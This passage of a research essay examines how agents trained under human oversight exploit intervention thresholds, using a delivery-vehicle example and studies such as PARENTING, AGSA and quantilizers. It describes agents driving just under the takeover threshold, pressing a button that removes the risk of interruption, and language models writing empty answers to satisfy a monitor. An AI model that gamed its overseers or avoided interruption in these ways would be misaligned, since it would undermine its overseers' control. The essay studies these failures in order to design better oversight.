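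The car did better than its teacher when the teacher was poor, and crashed less often than cars trained with two other teacher-based methods. But it was also earning the task reward that the teacher used to judge it, so these results don't show how well the margin would work if the car were given a speed bonus.

### Penalizing the approach

Another way to create a margin is to penalize the steps that lead up to an intervention. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a real robot arm, which first learns a task from 20 demonstrations. A second policy then learns small corrections to the arm's movements. A person takes over when the movement looks likely to cause failure or damage, and lets go once the arm can recover.

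The agent loses 0.05 points for the final step before a takeover, 0.03 for the step before that, and 0.018 for the one before that. The arm makes seven steps a second, so the penalties cover less than half a second. Only the first two takeovers in each attempt count, so the penalties can't outweigh the 10 points for finishing the task.

Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the penalties on the easiest of their five tasks, fitting a peg into a hole. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalties, the robot arm reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Removing the training term that copies the person's corrections lowered success to 20%. The penalties therefore seem useful mainly as a supplement to showing the robot what to do.

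Another task was to insert a lid into an opening, one edge first. A rival method, HIL-SERL, did this correctly 84% of the time. It would have scored 100% if pushing the lid straight through had counted, but that shortcut could damage the parts. The arm trained with Res-HIL inserted the lid correctly every time but took about three times as long. The two methods differ in several ways, so it isn't clear how much the penalties contributed to these differences in results.

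Like the labels in Expert Intervention Learning, these penalties would discourage the delivery vehicle from speeding up towards 31 but not from cruising at 29.

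## Can richer feedback lead the agent to the preferred behaviour?

An overseer who intervenes above 30 km/h stays silent whether the delivery vehicle drives at 20 or 29. To learn that 20 is better, the vehicle needs feedback that differs between the two speeds. The overseer could compare recordings of two drives, rate single drives, demonstrate good driving, or keep the controls after a takeover and drive the rest of the street properly. All of these take more of the overseer's time than staying silent.

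### What each signal costs the overseer

Comparisons require the least skill. The overseer watches one recording at 20 km/h and another at 29, then picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such choices, gives the chance of picking 20 as

$$P(20 \succ 29) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[r(20)-r(29)]\big)},$$

where $r$ is the value of each speed to the overseer and $\beta$ is how reliably the overseer's choices follow that value. With the squared loss $(v-20)^2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the overseer picks 20 over 29 about 98% of the time, but picks 20 over 21 only 51% of the time. An overseer who never made mistakes could find a single favourite among the 61 whole speeds from 0 to 60 with six comparisons of neighbouring speeds, because each answer rules out about half of those left. A real overseer can quickly get the vehicle to slow down from 29, but settling the last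 km/h or two takes far more answers.

Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes the same trade-off in robotics. Choosing between two recordings is often easier than demonstrating a task, but each answer carries little information, so a robot may need many more rounds. Bıyık's group had the robot pick the most informative questions, and it learned about ten times as much from each answer as with earlier methods. Their other methods let people say how strongly they prefer one option, or whether they want more or less of something, such as speed. Spoken corrections were almost twice as fast as comparisons, because people only had to watch one recording.

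Ratings also need only one recording, but they are harder to interpret. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. An overseer used to 40 km/h might praise a drive at 30 km/h, while an overseer used to 20 km/h would criticise it.

A demonstration gives the vehicle more information at once. If the overseer drives past pedestrians at 20 km/h and is a good driver, the vehicle can infer that the overseer prefers 20 km/h to every other speed they could have chosen. But according to Bıyık, adapting a general-purpose robot to a new task commonly takes hundreds of demonstrations, usually given by remote control. In simulations where the robot could choose what to ask for, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were best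 later, for fine-tuning.

When the overseer takes over, their correction is a short demonstration that starts from the vehicle's mistake. It shows the preferred speed only if the overseer keeps driving until the vehicle reaches that speed, and Expert Intervention Learning doesn't require them to.

### A penalty that grows with speed

Suppose the overseer's ratings become a penalty of $k(v-20)^2$, and the vehicle still earns one point per km/h. Leaving out interventions for now, its total reward is

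$$R(v) = v - k(v-20)^2.$$

The slope is $1 - 2k(v-20)$. Setting it to zero gives the best speed:

$$v^* = 20 + \frac{1}{2k}$$

| $k$ | Best speed (km/h) | Overseer's loss per street |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 20.05 | 0.0025 |

Raising this penalty tenfold, from $k=0.1$ to $k=1$, slowed the vehicle by 4.5 km/h, whereas raising the intervention penalty tenfold left its speed at 30 km/h.

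Graded feedback brings the vehicle closer to 20 km/h, but never quite to it. The penalty is flat at its lowest point, so going slightly over 20 adds almost no penalty while still earning the speed bonus. With $k=1$, going from 20 to 20.1 km/h adds a penalty of 0.01 points and earns a bonus of 0.1.

A constant penalty for each km/h above 20 could cancel the bonus completely, but if it were even slightly smaller than the bonus, the vehicle would drive at 60. With the squared penalty, by contrast, a value of $k$ that is somewhat too small only makes the vehicle somewhat too fast.

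The company could also drop the speed bonus and train on the ratings alone. The vehicle would then drive at 20 for any positive $k$. This makes sense if the overseer already considered delivery times when choosing 20 as the best speed, because a separate bonus would count them twice.

Ratings can also be wrong. If the rater consistently sees the vehicle as 3 km/h slower than it is, the penalty becomes $k(v-23)^2$ and the best speed becomes $23 + 1/(2k)$. The target shifts by the full 3 km/h, whatever the value of $k$. Random errors in judging speed leave the best speed unchanged if they average zero and have the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every speed, because they then add a constant $k\sigma^2$ to the average penalty.

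A rating scale with only a few grades brings thresholds back. Suppose the overseer rates speeds up to 22 km/h as very good, speeds up to 30 as good, and anything faster as bad, with penalties of 0, 10 and 100 points. The vehicle with the speed bonus earns 22 points at 22 km/h and 20 points at 30, so it settles at 22, the highest speed rated very good. If the penalty for "good" is only five points, the vehicle earns 25 points at 30 km/h and goes back to that speed.

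### The parallel with sales bonuses

Economists have studied a similar problem in how companies pay staff. Suppose a salesperson gets a €1,000 bonus for making 100 sales in a month. If they have made 98 by the last day, two more are worth €500 each. If they have made only 60, or have already reached 100, another sale that day earns them nothing, so they may as well hold it over until next month. If the company pays €10 per sale instead, every sale is worth the same whenever it happens.

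*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) analyses a worker who adjusts their effort as results come in. Under the paper's assumptions, the best contract for the employer is linear, paying a fixed amount plus a constant share of the total result. If pay instead jumped when the total reached a certain level, the worker would vary their effort according to how close the total was to that level.

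Field evidence suggests that people respond to such steps. *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (Oyer, 1998) found that manufacturers' sales tended to rise at the end of the company's financial year and dip at the start of the next, even after allowing for ordinary seasonal changes. This fits salespeople and managers working to annual targets, though the study infers their incentives from company-level sales. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) used records of individual deals at a software company whose commission rates rose with a salesperson's sales in the quarter. Salespeople gave larger discounts to close deals in the quarters when doing so earned them the most commission, and the resulting mispricing cost the company 6 to 8% of its revenue.

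The delivery vehicle could do something similar if the overseer judged its average speed over a day. Suppose traffic holds it to 15 km/h on half its streets, and the overseer steps in only if the daily average exceeds 30. The vehicle with the speed bonus can then drive at 45 on the other half. The overseer's average loss is 325 points per street, compared with 62.5 if the limit of 30 applied to each street separately. With a graded penalty on each street and $k=1$, the vehicle drives at 20.5 wherever traffic allows, even if traffic slowed it earlier in the day.

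The case for linear pay applies only partly here. A worker usually finds each additional hour of effort harder than the last, so a constant rate of pay leads to a moderate amount of work. The vehicle's bonus and a linear penalty are both constant per km/h, so one outweighs the other at every speed. The case still supports using an incentive that doesn't depend on how close the agent is to a limit.

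### Adding comparisons to interventions

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) combined interventions with comparisons in gridworlds, simple environments where an agent moves between squares, some of which are dangerous. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent may pause and ask its overseer, called the parent, to choose between two actions, or to reject both if they are too dangerous. In familiar surroundings, the agent acts by itself and records short clips of its behaviour. The parent later compares pairs of clips that start from the same state.

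The agent doesn't add these answers to a task reward. It trains its policy directly to predict which action the parent would prefer. For a single clear preference, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\pi(a_{\text{preferred}}\mid s)}{\pi(a_{\text{preferred}}\mid s)+\pi(a_{\text{other}}\mid s)}.$$

If the delivery vehicle chose 20 km/h with probability 0.1 and 29 km/h with probability 0.4, and the parent preferred 20, the loss would be $-\log(0.1/0.5) \approx 1.6$. Training lowers the loss by making 20 more likely relative to 29. The speed bonus isn't part of this loss, so it can't make the vehicle favour higher speeds again.

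An agent that maximizes a score learned from the comparisons may still not behave as the overseer prefers. Frye and Feige point out that comparing clips of equal length doesn't reveal whether to add a constant to every moment's score or subtract one. Suppose the vehicle learns a score of $-(v-20)^2/100$ per second, where $v$ is its speed in km/h. On a 500-metre street it gets 0 points at 20 km/h and about −50 at 29, so it drives at 20. Subtracting two points from every second's score would fit the same comparisons equally well. But the street takes 90 seconds at 20 km/h and only 62 at 29, so the totals become −180 and about −174, and the vehicle drives at 29. Designers can avoid this by tuning the constant, but Frye and Feige note that each task would need its own tuning.

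In one gridworld, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. Frye and Feige trained it 1,000 times with each method and averaged the number of deaths before it learned the best route.

| Method | Deaths | Choices between actions | Comparisons of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | – | – |
| Comparisons of clips only | 47 | – | 51 |
| Both, with few pauses | 15 | 25 | 6 |
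| Both, with frequent pauses | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The parent answered about 50 questions in both the second and the last row, but the agent in the last row asked before acting. Comparisons of past behaviour can teach the vehicle to prefer 20, but only after it has driven at 29 or 31.

Another gridworld had a square where the agent might be interrupted, and a button that removed this risk. An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal quickly will learn to press the button. After 50 questions, the agent trained with Parenting never pressed it in 100 trials, because the parent never preferred clips that showed the agent pressing it.

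Relying on the parent's judgement could limit the agent to the parent's skill. To avoid this, Frye and Feige gradually lengthened the clips, so that the parent could see the benefits of a move without having thought of it. In a plant-watering task, the parent's own strategy watered about two plants per episode. After 1,000 questions at each clip length from one to four steps, the agent watered nearly as many as an ordinary reinforcement learner, which watered more than five.

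That is a large number of questions for such a small garden, and the parent was a program that calculated the value of each clip exactly. A human parent would make mistakes and get tired. *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety* (2019), a summary by Faculty, the company where Frye and Feige worked, lists as one of the next steps testing whether the method uses human input efficiently enough to be practical.

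### Feedback from people who make mistakes

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan used real people to test a method that combines interventions, ratings and comparisons. In this method, AGSA, a second program called the gating agent decides when the person should take over driving a simulated car. After each takeover, the person says whether it came at a good moment and whether they had driven better than in the previous takeover.

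College students trained the cars with random delays in the controls. The AGSA car completed 40% of its test drives, compared with 19% for RLIF. The students had to watch or drive for about 40% of the training steps instead of all of them, and they reported much less stress.

The AGSA car also had a higher safety cost, which counts collisions and leaving the road, at 5.8 per test drive compared with 3.9. This may only be because it got further. Its total reward was higher by about the same proportion, so the safety cost per point of reward was almost equal. Three training runs per method are too few to tell whether the car was more or less careful.

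AGSA uses the ratings and comparisons only to train the gating agent. The car still gets RLIF's intervention-only reward. Richer feedback therefore improves the threshold, but the car's reward still doesn't favour one tolerated behaviour over another.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, instead use people's corrections to guide the robot's actions. Even skilled operators are inconsistent in delicate situations, so their method, SiLRI, follows them more closely where they are consistent. It fits a normal distribution to the corrections in each state $s$, with mean $\mu_h(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h(s)$, and has the robot maximize its task reward subject to

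$$\|\mu_\pi(s) - \mu_h(s)\| \le \kappa\,\sigma_h(s),$$

where $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the robot's own average action and $\kappa$ sets how much freedom it gets. SiLRI enforces this limit with a separate multiplier for each state.

In one task, a robot arm had to hang a decorative knot on a hook. The knot was floppy and the hook was small, so the operators often fumbled. SiLRI reached a stable 100% success rate after an hour. HG-DAgger, which only copies corrections, did well at first but dropped to 40% as more poor corrections came in. When Zhao and colleagues gave imitation a fixed weight in another task, the robot again learned quickly but got worse later.

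These robots earned their task reward by finishing the job, which the operators also wanted. For the vehicle with the speed bonus, the same constraint would create a new tolerated region. If the overseer's corrections average 20 km/h with a standard deviation of 3, and $\kappa=1$, the vehicle drives at 23 km/h. More consistent corrections would bring it closer to 20. But the corrections might vary for a good reason that the vehicle can't see, such as children playing near the kerb, and the vehicle would then get more freedom where it should be careful.

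### What silence is evidence of

The overseer may not need to give any new feedback if the vehicle interprets the existing feedback better. Jeon and colleagues suggest treating every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. If a person is more likely to choose options that are better for them, the chance that they choose option $c$ from the set $\mathcal C$ is

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal C}\exp(\beta\, r(c'))},$$

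where $r(c)$ is the value of what the robot does as a result. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and gives more weight to those that make the person's choices likely.

A person with an off switch can press it or do nothing, and pressing it suggests that they would rather have the robot stand still than carry on. If we count the effort of taking over as part of the choice, the overseer's silence at 29 km/h suggests only that they prefer driving at 29 to taking over. It doesn't suggest that they prefer 29 to 20, since 20 wasn't one of the options. Similarly, in MILE, the intervention model with a penalty for taking over, the robot takes silence to mean that its behaviour was within an acceptable range, as Bıyık explains.

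With a good enough model of the overseer, the vehicle could even work out the preferred speed from the threshold. Suppose it knows that the overseer loses $(v-p)^2$ points at speed $v$ but doesn't know the preferred speed $p$. If taking over costs $c$ points, a consistent overseer steps in above $p + \sqrt{c}$. The vehicle observes a threshold of 30, so it concludes that

$$p = 30 - \sqrt{c}.$$

With the correct cost of 100 points, this gives 20 km/h. If the vehicle assumes that a takeover costs only one point, it infers a preference for 29 km/h, which is almost the same as treating silence as approval. If it assumes 225 points, it infers 15 km/h. If the overseer minded slow driving as much as fast driving, there would also be a threshold at 10 km/h, and the vehicle could take the midpoint of the two thresholds without knowing the cost.

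The vehicle also needs to know how consistent the overseer is. Suppose it is deciding whether the overseer prefers 20 or 29 km/h, and assumes $\beta = 0.05$ and a takeover cost of 100 points. It then expects silence at 29 km/h on 72% of streets if the overseer prefers 20, and on 99% if the overseer prefers 29. After ten silent streets, the odds in favour of 29 are about 25 to 1. But if the overseer is much more consistent, with $\beta = 1$, silence at 29 was almost certain either way and is almost no evidence for 29. If the overseer prefers 20, the vehicle has become confident in the wrong answer because it expected more interventions than a consistent overseer would make.

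In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their illustration, a shopper buys the expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they prefer to pay more.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through gridworlds with lava. Wrong assumptions about the available routes often made no difference to the robot's behaviour, but some were disastrous. If the person could choose only among bad routes, and the robot believed that every route they had rejected was better, it inferred the opposite of what they wanted. In the worst category of error, the average loss was about nine times that of the next worst, and it came mostly from a few extreme cases.

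The experiments tested only demonstrations, but the same mistake could happen with silence. An overseer who is watching another vehicle can only stay silent. A vehicle that assumes the overseer could have taken over will treat silence at 50 km/h as evidence that this speed is acceptable. A vehicle should therefore learn from silence only when it has good reason to think the overseer was paying attention.

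Silence would also be more informative if objecting were easier. Suppose the overseer has a "slower" button that takes one point of effort to press. A consistent overseer would press it whenever the vehicle was more than 1 km/h too fast, so silence at 29 km/h would suggest a preference close to 29 or above. Jeon and colleagues propose also learning from which kind of feedback a person chooses. An overseer who takes over when they could have pressed the button probably thinks the vehicle is more than a few km/h too fast.

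### Limiting how hard the agent optimizes

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, work without new feedback. They limit how strongly an agent pursues the reward it already has. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what people usually do. It ranks these actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

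Suppose careful human drivers pass pedestrians at speeds spread evenly between 15 and 25 km/h. A vehicle with the speed bonus would drive between 24 and 25 km/h with $q=0.1$, and between 20 and 25 km/h with $q=0.5$. A maximizer with the same reward and overseer would drive at 30 km/h.

The quantilizer never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution. If costs can't be negative, its expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. Suppose human drivers take a short cut along the pavement on one street in 10,000. With $q=0.1$, the vehicle does so on at most one street in 1,000, even if nobody has thought to penalize it. If the short cut saved time, a maximizer would take it at every opportunity.

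This protection depends on the base distribution, much as RIFT depends on its prior policy. If the drivers' speeds were spread between 15 and 35 km/h and the overseer still penalized speeds above 30, the top tenth would be the speeds from 28 to 30, so the quantilizer would work just inside the threshold.

MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent makes a series of separate choices. With $q=0.1$, three choices in a row can make a particular sequence up to 1,000 times as likely as under human driving. For a single choice of speed, the vehicle could draw ten speeds from the human records and take the best, which also makes no speed more than ten times as likely. It is less clear how to do this for a complex agent, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

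### Does a richer signal give the agent more to exploit?

A graded signal creates incentives that an intervention-only reward does not. Suppose an automated rater gives three extra points whenever sun glare hides part of the picture. A vehicle that already drives at 20 km/h and is penalised only for interventions gains nothing from glare. If it is also rated, it gains three points on every street that faces the sun, so it may start taking detours to reach those streets. Similarly, some language models under a proportional penalty gave up on their task and wrote empty answers that the monitor scored as harmless.

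Whether this matters more than the slack inside a threshold depends on how wrong the ratings can be. Suppose the company trains the vehicle on ratings alone, and every rating is within $E$ points of the overseer's true value. The rating for 20 km/h is then at most $E$ points below its true value, and the top-rated speed has a rating at least as high. The true value of the top-rated speed is at most $E$ points below its rating, so choosing it loses at most $2E$ points compared with 20 km/h. With $E=10$, the loss is at most 20 points per street, compared with the 100 the overseer loses when the vehicle with the speed bonus drives at the threshold.

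The objection is much stronger if the agent can reach situations where the ratings are badly wrong. This is a particular risk when a model learns the ratings from a limited set of examples. Xue and colleagues tried training the learner directly on the score that AGSA had learned from people's comparisons. On a simulated hopping robot, the average result fell from 94 to about −3, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. They blame poor generalization: the score was learned from stretches where the simulated human was in control, and the learner visited other situations. The experiment therefore shows that a learned score can fail, but not that the robot found a loophole. On a running robot with the most skilled simulated human, direct training did slightly better, at 94 compared with 90.

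An agent can exploit errors in a threshold too. On wide streets, where the vehicle looks 8 km/h slower than it is, the agent can drive at 38 km/h without an intervention, and the overseer loses 324 points per street. With a graded penalty and $k=1$, the same error raises the agent's best speed from 20.5 to 28.5 km/h, and the overseer loses 72 points.

The overseer can also keep the threshold as a backstop. With the speed bonus and a graded penalty of $k=0.1$, the vehicle drives at 25 km/h, so the threshold of 30 has no effect. If the ratings stop working, the speed bonus takes the vehicle up to 30 instead of 60. For this to help, the two signals shouldn't share errors, so the ratings could come from the video while the intervention depends on a sensor in the wheels.
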